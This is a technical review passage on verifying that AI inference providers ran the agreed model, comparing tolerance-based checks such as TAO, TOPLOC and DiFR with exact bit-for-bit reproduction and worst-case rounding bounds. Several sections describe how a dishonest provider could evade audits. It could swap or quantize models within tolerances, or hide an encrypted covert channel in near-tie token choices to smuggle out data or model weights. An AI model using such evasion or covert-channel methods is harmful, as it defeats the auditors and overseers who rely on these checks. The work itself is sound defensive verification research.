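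TAO does not directly check the percentiles between its caps. In the example, an error at the 75th percentile could be as large as 12, because the next cap up is at the 99th. In their attack experiments, Yao and colleagues instead limited errors with a cap curve, which starts from zero and joins the caps with straight lines. The curve would allow an error of only about 7.6 at the 75th percentile. The simulated attackers therefore had less room than a real attacker would have under the acceptance rule, but the difference should usually be small because TAO's caps are close together.

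Sorting also discards the position of each error. In honest runs, the largest error falls wherever rounding is worst, but a dishonest provider can put it on whichever element matters most, such as the score of the token it wants the model to choose. A derived bound limits the error in each element separately, based on the numbers used to compute it, so an element computed from small numbers gets a small limit. The profile also ignores the sign of each error, so a provider could push every element in the same direction and still pass as long as the sizes of the errors were acceptable.

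The caps at the lowest percentiles could reject honest providers. If all 300 comparisons gave a difference of zero at the 1st percentile, the formula sets that cap to zero, and the safety factor cannot widen it. A new GPU that changed every element by a tiny amount would then fail the test.

Relative caps can catch errors that absolute caps miss, such as a very small element doubling or tripling in size. But relative errors become unstable near zero. If one GPU computes $10^{-8}$ and another $10^{-6}$, the absolute difference is about a millionth, but the relative difference can be as high as 9,900%. One such element in the calibration data would produce a relative cap at the 100th percentile that hardly constrains anything. Relative caps are more useful at the middle percentiles, as long as most elements are well away from zero.

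Some faults are too small for any of these caps to catch. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) tested a suite of tolerance-based checks against deliberate faults in 8-bit integer inference. Every check missed four of the five kinds of fault in the kernels' final stage in all 4,704 test cases, even when the fault corrupted every output element. The suite did catch faults in the operands (the calculation's inputs) in all 1,176 cases, because it compared the operands directly.

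### Thresholds on activations and probabilities

A checker can avoid the trouble with small numbers by ignoring them. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) compare only the 128 largest values in a language model's last hidden layer, from which the model computes its next-token scores. To test whether large values are more reliable, they generated text from 2,000 prompts and recomputed the layer at the 2,048th token. Of the 8.2 million values, 16,071 changed by a hundred or more powers of two, because near-total cancellation had left almost nothing but rounding error. Of the 256,000 top values (128 per prompt), only one changed that much.

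The test counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent (the power of two) and rejects the claim if more than 38 do. It also limits the mean and median difference in the remaining digits. Across several GPU setups and three versions of the attention kernel, the worst honest run had 28 mismatches. The altered prompt that was hardest to detect, which told the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67.

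That gap is comfortable, but the one between bf16 and 8-bit floating point (FP8) is much smaller. Ong and colleagues think their method may distinguish the two reliably only when the provider and checker use the same device configuration and attention kernel. They also suggest the checker may have to predict how unstable each generation will be and set its threshold accordingly. Learned thresholds would then have some of the sensitivity to the input that derived bounds already have.

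*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold on probabilities. The provider records the next-token scores it used, and the scores are recomputed in FP32, either on a trusted processor or within a cryptographic proof, without revealing the model. For each token, the test measures the distance, from 0 to 1, between the recorded and recomputed probabilities. It flags a response if too many tokens exceed a chosen distance.

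For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest bf16 runs, 1.7% in FP8 runs and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter model replaced it. The last two averages are 100 or more times the first, but single responses were much harder to judge. At an estimated false-rejection rate of one in 100,000, the test caught 1.3% to 10.3% of FP8 responses, depending on the model and the questions, and 42% to 99% of responses from a substituted model.

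Low detection rates can be good enough if the checker audits many responses. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the test catches 1% of those, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection. But this only works for a provider that cheats repeatedly. Even at its best, the test misses almost 90% of FP8 answers, so it is little help to a customer who needs to know whether one particular answer is genuine.

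Guo and colleagues used both honest runs and dishonest responses to choose their thresholds. They considered only thresholds that caught 5% of the dishonest responses to a separate set of prompts. This makes the test more sensitive to the kinds of cheating they had in mind, whereas TAO's caps don't depend on any assumption about how a provider might cheat.

### Comparing sampled tokens

DiFR, published in November 2025, can test a provider using only the returned text and a shared random seed. A language model gives each possible next token a score $\ell_i$. A common sampling method adds random noise $g_i$, scaled by a temperature setting $T$, and picks the token with the highest total,

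$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same model and seed should pick the same token unless rounding has changed the order of two nearly equal totals. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs.

DiFR scores each token by taking the checker's highest total and subtracting the total of the token that the provider claims to have sampled. The score is zero if the claimed token has the highest total. If the highest total is 12.41, a claimed token with a total of 12.39 scores 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, but one with a total of 9.41 scores 3, which is much more suspicious.

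One token is weak evidence, because a model with a small misconfiguration still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time. DiFR therefore limits extreme scores and averages the rest over a batch of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues collected roughly a million tokens for each configuration they tested, using half to set up the test and half to evaluate it. The honest configurations included A100 and H200 GPUs, with the model running on either one GPU or four.

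Their main result is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization of the weights with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would reject far too much honest work. When the researchers considered only thresholds with a false-rejection rate below 1%, the AUC at 300 tokens fell to 0.977. The table gives this stricter measure for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested. A value of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance.

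| Departure from the agreed settings | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data (the KV cache) in FP8 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the shared seed, a checker can still measure how probable the provider's tokens are under the agreed model, but a provider that uses quantization can adjust its temperature until the average probability looks right. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, this adjustment reduced the simpler check almost to chance, while DiFR remained accurate.

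DiFR's treatment of extreme scores determines what it can detect, much as the choice of percentiles does in TAO. Capping scores at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization, which affects many tokens slightly, but it suits rare faults less well. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose at random between the model's top two candidates for 1% of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not separate this bug from honest noise, but a version of the test that kept only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such tests in parallel.

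The larger difficulty is deciding which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one token in a thousand scored above 4.02 in an honest run on an A100, but above 0.01 in an honest run on the same type of H200 as the checker's. With the FP8 cache on an H200, the figure was only 1.80. A threshold high enough to accept honest runs on both types of GPU therefore also accepts small departures from the specification, which is why the test missed the change in temperature. When the provider and checker used matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

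Honest runs with the Hugging Face software library differed even more. Their tokens with finite scores averaged 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. A score is infinite if the checker's settings rule the token out, which happened more often with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group for this model because they considered the differences too large to treat as noise. They say that what to tolerate is ultimately up to the user.

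That is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the claim that learned thresholds simply measure how honest machines behave. A provider using Hugging Face with the right weights and settings could fail a test calibrated without Hugging Face. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a method that uses a deliberate change, such as the FP8 cache, to define the largest acceptable difference. This is easier to set up and makes the choice of limit explicit, but a test based on the FP8 cache will accept providers that use one without saying so.

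Their audit of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B shows that a high score can be hard to interpret. It means that a service departs from the checker's specification, but the cause may be harmless. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each service at temperature zero, where the model always picks its top-scoring token and the seed doesn't matter. Groq scored between their own bf16 and FP8-cache runs, and Silicon Flow scored close to FP8, which it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference.

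A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider compresses the model's internal activations into a fingerprint, using a random projection known to both sides, and the checker measures how far this fingerprint is from its own. For 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens gave an AUC above 0.999, and with four tokens the stricter measure also reached 1.00. Activations reveal small differences even when the chosen token is the same. However, the provider must send extra data, and the fingerprint does not show whether the provider sampled the tokens properly. A provider could write any text, run the correct model on it and send a valid fingerprint.

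### Proof-of-learning

Researchers had already tried learned tolerances for checking neural-network training. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that a trainer save the model's weights at regular intervals and record the data used. A checker starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training steps up to the next saved set, and accepts that set if it lies within a distance $\delta$ of the checker's own result.

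The threshold $\delta$ lies above the largest error seen when honestly repeating a step and below the distance between two independently trained models. For a small image classifier, repeating one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating the whole training run gave an error of about 96% of it, even with the same starting weights and data order, so the checker has to work in short stretches. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that later work concluded that comparing weights within a tolerance is not robust, because a dishonest trainer can use the allowance for hardware differences to forge a proof.

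## The case for exact reproduction without any tolerance

Supporters of exact reproduction argue that every tolerance, however carefully derived or measured, shares the weakness of proof-of-learning, because a cheat can exploit any room left for honest rounding. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) object that tests such as TOPLOC treat hardware differences as too small to matter, although nobody has shown that this holds when a provider exploits them on purpose. The alternative is to remove the differences, so that the test can accept only one exact output.

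An exact check is also simpler because it needs no caps, safety factor or calibration runs. The provider can commit to a 32-byte hash of a tensor, since a checker with the same bits will compute the same hash.

### Hidden signals in rounding noise

Cankaya considers a provider with motives beyond saving money. Suppose two rival countries agree to limit AI development and audit each other's data centres. Either country might break the agreement where it expects an audit to miss the violation. Inspectors could record all the traffic that leaves a data centre, but a message hidden inside ordinary answers would still get out.

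A provider can hide such a message in choices that rounding could explain. When a model's two best tokens have nearly equal scores, an honest run could produce either, so the provider can choose between them to send one bit. In three small language models, Cooper and colleagues found that the two best tokens were within 0.1 nats of each other at about 1% of positions. A gap of 0.1 nats means that one token is about 10% more probable than the other. Switching GPU types in ordinary bf16 runs typically shifted the gap by 0.06 nats, so a checker that allows for such shifts has to accept either token at many of these positions.

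As a rough illustration that is not from either paper, one bit at 1% of token positions amounts to 10,000 bits per million tokens. The marketplace OpenRouter handles about two trillion tokens a day, according to figures Cankaya cites. At that volume, the channel could carry 2.5 gigabytes a day, enough to smuggle out a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model in under two days.

Statistical checks such as DiFR limit how much a provider can send through its token choices, because a provider that used every near-tie would pick the second-best token more often than honest runs do. But they cannot reduce this capacity to zero, because they have to accept second-best tokens at the honest rate. An encrypted message looks random, so the choices of a provider that keeps to this rate can look like noise. Higher precision reduces the capacity only in proportion to the tolerance. About one position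 in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001 nats, so a tolerance a hundred times smaller would still leave about a hundredth of the capacity. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no precision short of exactness rules out accidental token changes, and the same reasoning applies to deliberate ones.

Rounding noise can hide unreported work as well as messages. A provider could add unreported requests to a batch, which would change the rounding of the requests it does report. To test whether an approximate comparison would reveal this, Cankaya ran a model on an A100 and replayed the work on an H100. Using the wrong batch size made the difference between the two runs only 3% to 8% larger than using the right one, too little to detect. Using the wrong attention software made the difference 5 to 10 times as large.

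### Making every GPU round alike

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), at least two providers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power determines who is wrong. For a training job, the providers compare hashes of saved states to find the training step where they diverged, then compare hashes of each operator's inputs and outputs within that step to find the first operator on which they disagree. The referee re-runs only that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee accepts an honest provider's result if there is one, but accepts a wrong result if all the providers cheat.

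Verde's search can stop at the first difference, unlike TAO's, because honest providers use RepOps, a library that returns identical bits on different GPUs. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes many output elements in parallel but adds the products for each element one at a time, in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential. The library covers every operator needed by the Llama family and by DistilBERT, a small text-analysis model. It supports only FP32, because fewer GPUs follow IEEE 754 consistently in 16-bit formats. It guarantees identical results only when each provider uses a single GPU.

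Arun and colleagues measured the extra running time compared with ordinary PyTorch in FP32:

| Workload | T4 (16 GB) | A100 (40 GB) | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, inference | 74% | 84% | – |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | – |
| Llama 1B, inference | 218% | 58% | – |
| Llama 1B, training | 374% | 67% | – |
| Llama 8B, inference | – | – | 98% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | – | – | 126% |

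Arun and colleagues give inconsistent figures for large matrix multiplications alone. The overhead is below 30% in their introduction, 30% to 60% in a later section, and in the benchmarks about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090. With two providers and a 98% overhead, running the 8-billion-parameter model takes about four times as much computing time as one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof would take far more, by their estimate at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself. But most services run language models in bf16 on tensor cores, which are much faster than ordinary FP32, so the table understates how much switching to RepOps would slow them down.

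An earlier method for checking training, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, computes each operation in 64 bits and rounds the result to 32. It logs how it rounded values close to a rounding boundary, so that a checker can round them the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, the method makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produces 18 megabytes of logs per step for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. It also assumes that hardware differences never exceed what the extra precision can absorb.

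Additions can follow a fixed order and still run in parallel. Cooper and colleagues' library, ReproFuse, cuts a long sum into segments whose boundaries depend only on the sum's length, adds up the segments in parallel and combines the partial sums in a set order. For five of six matrix shapes typical of text generation, this was 1.9 to 5.6 times faster than computing the sum without splitting it. The multiplications gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. But ReproFuse, like RepOps, has to avoid tensor cores, because their internal rounding varies between GPU generations. Its matrix multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as tensor-core ones during text generation and 5.6 times as long during prompt processing.

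ReproFuse leaves attention to ordinary kernels, which is enough to prevent scores from matching exactly across GPU types. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, all three GPU types generated the same text for every problem but one, whereas ordinary bf16 runs diverged on 31% to 100% of problems. However, the gap between the two highest scores was exactly the same on an H100 as on the other GPUs at only 9.6% of positions. A checker that compared hashes of the scores would therefore usually reject honest work, even though one that compared the text would almost always accept it.

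*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the numbers don't overflow, and a language model run this way produced identical scores on ARM and x86-64 processors. But in an image-segmentation test, the integer model's scores differed from the floating-point version's by up to 0.049, although both selected the same pixels. The customer would therefore have to accept the integer version as the agreed model.

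### Reproducing an ordinary run

Cankaya has the provider keep its software unchanged and record the settings that determine the exact bits of the result: the GPU model, weights, division of work among GPUs, software (including any custom kernels) and batch size at each forward pass. The experiments used unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running language models, without any determinism settings.

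Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per pass. The checker doesn't need to see other users' requests, because their content never affected the result in Cankaya's tests. If a server mixes prompt processing and text generation in one pass, it must also record which requests were at which stage and how long each one was.

With this record, a checker can repeat the run on the same type of GPU or predict its roundings on an ordinary processor. Cankaya wrote an emulator that makes these predictions. It imitates an A100's tensor core by lining up a group of products in a 26-bit window, cutting off whatever falls outside and adding the rest as integers. For exponentials, it looks up the GPU's result in a 4-gigabyte table, which Cankaya made by trying every possible 32-bit input. A catalogue lists which kernel Nvidia's closed-source matrix library,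 cuBLAS, uses for each matrix shape.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. For the feed-forward blocks, which contain much of the model's matrix multiplication, the emulator matched open-source kernels bit for bit on Nvidia's A100 (Ampere), L40 and L40S (Ada Lovelace), and H100 (Hopper) GPUs. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million values from an attention block at 4,000 tokens, and a complete pass through the model with shorter inputs. In the tests against cuBLAS with the catalogue, the only mismatch was on the H100 with a 100-token input, where 38% of one operator's values differed because cuBLAS had used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover.

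Emulation is slow, so a checker would audit a random sample. If a provider misreports a fraction $p$ of its records, the chance that $k$ audits include at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If 0.1% of records are misreported, an audit of 3,200 sequences has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that a daily audit of this size would occupy about three server processors before emulation overhead, which multiplies that number by at least ten.

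This estimate may be much too low. Badash and colleagues also simulate tensor cores on an ordinary processor, and their simulator matched the hardware in all 100,000 random tests. But it took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the same audit would need about 16,000 such chips running all day (a calculation from the two papers' figures). Their code is unoptimized and a server processor is faster, so the actual requirement is probably much lower. A checker that owns the right GPU can avoid simulation.

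Exact reproduction prevents a provider from passing off a deliberate choice of token as noise, but the provider still controls some of what goes into the record. It could add dummy requests to try several batch sizes, then keep the one whose rounding produces the token it wants. The check would still pass because the record would be truthful. To prevent this completely, someone else would have to set the batch sizes or verify that they were necessary.

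Batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result at any batch size, would remove this freedom. But they would also remove the numerical evidence of unreported requests, so Cankaya suggests that inspectors could require kernels whose results depend on batch size. Even those kernels don't always leave evidence, because changing the batch size no longer changed the results of prompt processing for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

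### Determinism on one machine

TAO also uses determinism settings, but only to help each machine repeat its own results. Yao and colleagues fix the random seeds, turn off fast approximate arithmetic, stop the software from choosing kernels by timing them and select deterministic library routines. On Qwen3-8B, these settings increased latency by 0.3%. They don't make an A100 add numbers in the same order as an H100, so TAO still needs a tolerance, and the 0.3% increase is weak evidence of how much latency identical results across devices would add.

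Other systems keep the equality check but restrict the hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) requires a single GPU architecture and notes that the determinism settings in PyTorch and TensorFlow cover only some operations. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical bits only within one deployment and counts each GPU architecture as a separate deployment.

### Which objections remain

Yao and colleagues argue that exact replay means giving up mature vendor libraries, forces engineers to redesign parallel sums by hand, and constrains hardware that is nondeterministic by design. For inference on Nvidia GPUs, Cankaya's results weaken much of this argument, because the provider kept its usual libraries and truly random variation was rare. With the emulator, a checker must know which GPU the provider used but does not need to own one.

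Providers that have to make their results independent of batch size still lose speed. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, another widely used serving program, reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on batches of stored requests. In another test, only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, but throughput for the whole group fell by 56%. Their own system, which re-checks only the request that needs it, stayed within 3% of normal speed. Better kernels may also help. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models.

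Most of the engineering work now falls to the checker instead of the provider. Somebody has to model every new GPU, attention kernel and library version, and the differences can be substantial. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed one model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The emulator doesn't yet handle AMD hardware or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. It also doesn't cover training, where atomic additions are more common.

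The dependence on a complete record is harder to remove. If an honest provider forgets to report a library update or logs the wrong batch size, its output can fail the equality check just as a substituted model's would, and the failure alone doesn't show which happened. Providers may also refuse to disclose custom kernels that give them a commercial advantage. Inspectors enforcing a treaty might be able to demand that information, but a customer buying answers from a marketplace usually can't.

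## How loose the worst-case bounds are

A checker that cannot get a complete record of the provider's settings has to allow for some rounding error. Worst-case bounds derived from the arithmetic are often hundreds or thousands of times larger than the errors honest machines make, but the gap depends heavily on what the checker compares. It is wide for long sums in FP32 and small for stored bf16 outputs, where the largest errors from honest machines come very close to the bound.

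### Where the slack comes from

In the earlier example of 4,096 FP32 numbers, each of size about 1, the worst-case bound allowed an error of about 1, and TAO's probabilistic bound allowed about 0.06. If the signs are random, a kernel that adds the numbers from left to right typically has an error of about 0.00007.

That last figure is an estimate that assumes the rounding errors behave like noise and the numbers are not whole, since FP32 would add ones and minus ones exactly. After $k$ additions the running total is typically around $\sqrt{k}$, so its root-mean-square size over the whole sum is about 45. Rounding a number of that size typically causes an error of about 1.1 millionths. Because the signs of the 4,095 errors vary, their total is typically only about 64 times as large as one error.

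The worst-case bound is therefore almost 14,000 times the typical error. Dropping its assumptions one at a time shows where that factor comes from:

| Assumption | Error in the total |
|---|---|
| Every number goes through 4,095 additions, and every rounding is as large as possible and in the same direction | 1.0 |
| As above, but each number goes only through the additions from its own position onwards | 0.5 |
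| As above, but positive and negative numbers cancel in the running total | 0.008 |
| As above, but the roundings vary in size and direction | 0.00007 |

Adding up absolute values ignores the cancellation between positive and negative numbers and makes the bound about 60 times larger. Assuming that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction multiplies the bound by about another 110. The probabilistic bound accounts for cancellation between rounding errors but still adds up absolute values, so it is about 850 times larger than the typical error. Yao and colleagues also attribute the remaining looseness of their probabilistic bounds to mixed signs.

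A checker cannot just use the actual running totals, because they depend on the order of addition. A kernel that added all the positive numbers first would reach a total of about 2,000 before coming back down, and its typical error would be about 0.002, or 26 times larger. A kernel that added 64 groups of 64 numbers and then combined the results would typically be wrong by only 0.000013. A bound that holds for every kernel has to cover the worst order, which accounts for some of the slack but lets the checker use the bound without knowing which kernel the provider ran.

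### Measurements in FP32

Yao and colleagues compared observed errors with derived bounds across all the operators of the older text-analysis model BERT-large, the language model Qwen3-8B, and the image classifier ResNet-152. They sorted both the errors and the bounds by order of magnitude.

| Model | Observed differences between GPUs | Derived bounds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | At most $10^{-6}$ for 80% of operators | Around $10^{-3}$ for 69% of operators |
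| Qwen3-8B | Mostly $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Mostly $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| ResNet-152 | Around $10^{-5}$ | Around $10^{-5}$, with a longer tail of large values |

For the first two models, both transformers, the paper reports worst-case bounds 100 to 1,000 times larger than the observed errors. The gap is much smaller for ResNet-152, and the paper does not explain why. The difference comes mostly from ResNet-152's bounds, which are about a hundred times smaller than BERT-large's, while its observed errors are if anything larger.

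These figures are good evidence that the gap is large for transformers, but they do not measure it precisely. They compare two distributions, so they don't give the ratio for any particular output element. The observed errors are differences between the outputs of two GPUs, so any error the GPUs share cancels out. It is also unclear from the paper whether the plotted bounds are deterministic or probabilistic, and the two differ by a factor of 16 for a sum of 4,096 numbers.

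The paper's abstract gives the same range, 100 to 1,000 times, for how much tighter the learned thresholds are. But TAO's caps include a safety factor of three, so its acceptance regions should differ by less than the raw errors do.

Engineers who check for hardware faults face a similar problem, except that no one is being dishonest. A faulty chip can return a wrong matrix product without warning, so some systems add up each row of the product and compare the total with one computed by adding up the rows of the second matrix before multiplying. The two totals should match, but they differ slightly even on a healthy chip because the additions happen in a different order, so the system raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a threshold.

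Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, compute this threshold from the average and spread of each matrix's entries, multiplied by a constant measured on the hardware. Their method is partly derived and partly learned, and it does not give a worst-case guarantee. In FP32, with random entries between −1 and 1, the threshold was 7 to 20 times the actual difference for matrices from 128 by 128 to 2,048 by 2,048. In FP64, it was 7 to 15 times the actual difference. They report no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration.

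A-ABFT, a probabilistic method from 2014, gave FP32 thresholds 321 to 633 times the actual difference on the same matrices. It bounds the error of each calculation separately, adds the two bounds, and scales everything by the largest product. Across all the number formats tested, V-ABFT's thresholds were 6 to 48 times tighter than A-ABFT's. Gao and colleagues also say that purely analytical bounds are 10,000 to 100,000 times too large. They did not measure this themselves, but the factor of 14,000 in the example above falls within their range.

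Cancellation between positive and negative numbers is only part of the explanation, because the gap remains when their calibration matrices have only positive entries. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices in FP32 on an H100, their fitted formula gives a largest relative difference of about $4u$. In the worst case, each product in the total goes through 2,047 roundings, which would permit an error of about $2{,}000u$ (this calculation is not in the paper). Most of that factor of 500 must come from rounding errors that cancel one another and from the GPU adding in parallel.

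The worst-case bound also gets looser as the sum gets longer. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, measured rounding noise on an H100 for sums of 1,024 to 65,536 products. Relative to the magnitude of the outputs, the noise grew roughly as the length to the power 0.57, close to the square root that the noise model predicts. For numbers with random signs, the worst-case bound relative to output magnitude grows as the length to the power 1.5. From the shortest sum to the longest, the noise would increase about 11 times and the bound about 500 times.

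But they did not find one formula that fits every machine. The power was 0.59 for strictly sequential addition and 0.20 for a CPU library that adds numbers in blocks. On the H100, inputs in FP16 (another 16-bit format) gave 1.2 to 1.76 times as much noise as bf16 inputs, although the GPU adds both in FP32. A limit close to honest error therefore has to fit the particular library and format. A checker can set it using measurements or a detailed contract from the vendor.

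### Why bf16 gives such a different result

Song's tests of rounding contracts seem to contradict this. Song ran two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, in bf16 on twelve prompts each, then recalculated every block of the computation in 64-bit arithmetic from the same recorded inputs. Song divided each error by the largest error the contract permits. The highest ratio was 0.994 for Qwen and 0.990 for Llama, so by this measure the derived limit is almost as tight as possible.

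When a kernel stores an FP32 total in bf16, the final rounding can account for most of the combined error limit. If the kernel adds 4,096 positive numbers, Song's default contract allows an accumulation error of about 0.002% of the total, while storing the total in bf16 can add an error of up to 0.39%. The accumulation limit may be hundreds of times too large, but it makes up only about 0.5% of the combined limit.

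Honest machines do, by contrast, reach the storage limit. Rounding to the nearest bf16 number causes almost the maximum relative error whenever the exact value lies halfway between two neighbours just above a power of two, and among a very large number of outputs, some will lie there. Song's highest ratios were between 0.69 and 0.83 where the total error depended more on sums of products, element-wise functions or attention.

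The maximum error can also be much closer to the bound than the average error. If values fall at random between neighbouring bf16 numbers, the average storage error is only about 36% of the limit. TAO's comparison sorts typical errors for whole operators, so it would not show that a few elements come close to their bounds.

Gao and colleagues also tested bf16, but their threshold was 48 times the actual difference for the smallest matrices and 158 times for the largest. They checked row totals, and the rounding errors in the many stored outputs that make up each total partly cancel. Their matrices had random entries between 0 and 1, so the expected total is easy to calculate. The threshold stays close to 1% of that total at every size, while the actual difference falls from about 0.02% to 0.005% as the matrices grow. This is compatible with Song's result, because the rounding error in a single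 bf16 output can reach its bound even though the error in a total of 2,048 outputs almost never does.

A limit can be close to the error an honest provider produces and still be large relative to the output. In Song's tests, the median permitted error ranged from 0.4% of the output for some matrix multiplications to 2.9% for others, with attention at 1.5% to 1.8%. The worst-case bound for summing 4,096 positive numbers in FP32 is only 0.024% of the total. Relative to honest error, this bound is far looser than Song's limits, but it leaves a dishonest provider much less room to change the result.

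Much of the bound's width in bf16 comes from comparing a rounded output with an unrounded reference. If a checker started from the same inputs and also rounded its result to bf16, it would usually get exactly the value that the provider stored. In the earlier example with random signs, two FP32 totals that differed by 0.00007 would, by a rough estimate, round to different bf16 numbers only about once in a thousand cases. Those numbers would be a full step apart, which can be twice the storage limit. A per-element limit would have to allow that step for every element, whereas percentile caps could require nearly all elements to match.

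Another option is to check the result before the kernel rounds it to bf16. Rounding discards 16 of the 24 significant binary digits, and Gao and colleagues estimate that a check on the FP32 value can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check on the rounded value can. Napolean and colleagues do this with an unmodified library by having it output FP32 and converting the result to bf16 after the check. They calculate that on an H100 the extra memory traffic adds about 11% to the multiplication's time for sums of 4,096 products and 3% for sums of 14,336.

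Both of these methods run on the machine that did the computation. A remote checker would need the provider to commit to the FP32 values, which take up twice as much space as bf16 values. The checker could then apply a tolerance to the FP32 result and require the conversion to bf16 to match exactly, because each FP32 value has only one correct bf16 rounding.

Even a well-designed contract becomes loose if it has to cover kernels that store the partial totals of a long sum in bf16, as some common matrix-multiplication kernels do. Song estimates that permitting this would make the limit 5 to 40 times wider, so the default contract requires FP32 partial totals.

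### Bounds that cover several operators

All the figures so far are for a single operator or block whose inputs the checker knows. If the checker knows only the inputs to an earlier operator, the bound must include the error that could build up over every step in between. Each operator has a maximum factor by which it can multiply an error, and a worst-case bound multiplies these factors together. The result is usually loose, because the error that one operator amplifies most is rarely the error that the previous one produced.

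Carried bounds also don't account for relationships between errors. If a program rounds a number $a$ and then subtracts the rounded value from itself, the result is exactly zero. A bound that treats the two copies as separate inputs allows their errors to go in opposite directions, for a total error of up to $2u|a|$.

Song tested the case where the checker has only the inputs and outputs of a whole transformer layer. A layer has an attention half and a feed-forward half, and each adds its result to a running list of numbers that passes through the network. The table compares the median permitted error with the change that the layer, or one of its halves, makes to that list.

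| Part covered by the bound | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward half | 4.8 times the change | 12.3 times |
| Attention half | $7.3 \times 10^{38}$ times | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ times |
| Whole layer | $7.2 \times 10^{87}$ times | $1.4 \times 10^{48}$ times |

Even a factor of 4.8 is useless, because any limit larger than the change would accept a provider that skipped that half of the layer. The much larger numbers for attention probably come from its exponentials. Song's limit contains a factor of $e^r$, where $r$ is the largest error the bound allows in an attention score. When the checker knows the inputs to the attention step, $r$ is small and the factor is close to 1. If $r$ reaches 90 under a carried bound, the factor is about $10^{39}$.

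Real errors do not grow like this, as TAO's measurements at different depths showed. Song also calculated an idealised limit from each layer's actual response to small changes at a particular token. It was only 0.067 times the layer's change for the Qwen model and 0.047 times for the Llama model. Such a limit would be usable, but using it means recalculating the layer's sensitivity for every token, which takes too much computation inside a cryptographic proof.

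This is why Song's design records the inputs to every matrix multiplication and attention step, and why TAO narrows each dispute to one operator. In ordinary dense transformers, Song's design records 6.7 to 7.8 times as many values as it would at the layer boundaries alone.

### What error analysis of a whole network can offer

Beuzeville and colleagues obtain much smaller numbers for complete networks by using the backward error instead of the error in the output. The backward error is the smallest change to the weights that would make exact arithmetic give the computed output. If it is one part in a million, the computed output is exactly right for a network whose weights differ from the real ones by at most a millionth of their size.

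Backward bounds do not multiply from layer to layer, because the analysis treats each layer's rounding errors as small changes to that layer's own weights. The bound has three versions for a layer in which each output is a sum of $n$ products. The figures here are for $n = 4{,}096$ in FP32 and exclude error from the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each output.

| What the analysis assumes | Largest relative change in a weight | For $n = 4{,}096$ |
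|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the signs of the roundings | About $nu$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Roundings average zero | About $\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\lambda = 1$ |
| Weights also behave like independent random numbers that average zero | About $2.5u$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The last version does not depend on the size of the layer. When the weights average zero, the running totals stay small, and so do the rounding errors. The same effect made the typical error in the sum of 4,096 numbers much smaller than its bounds.

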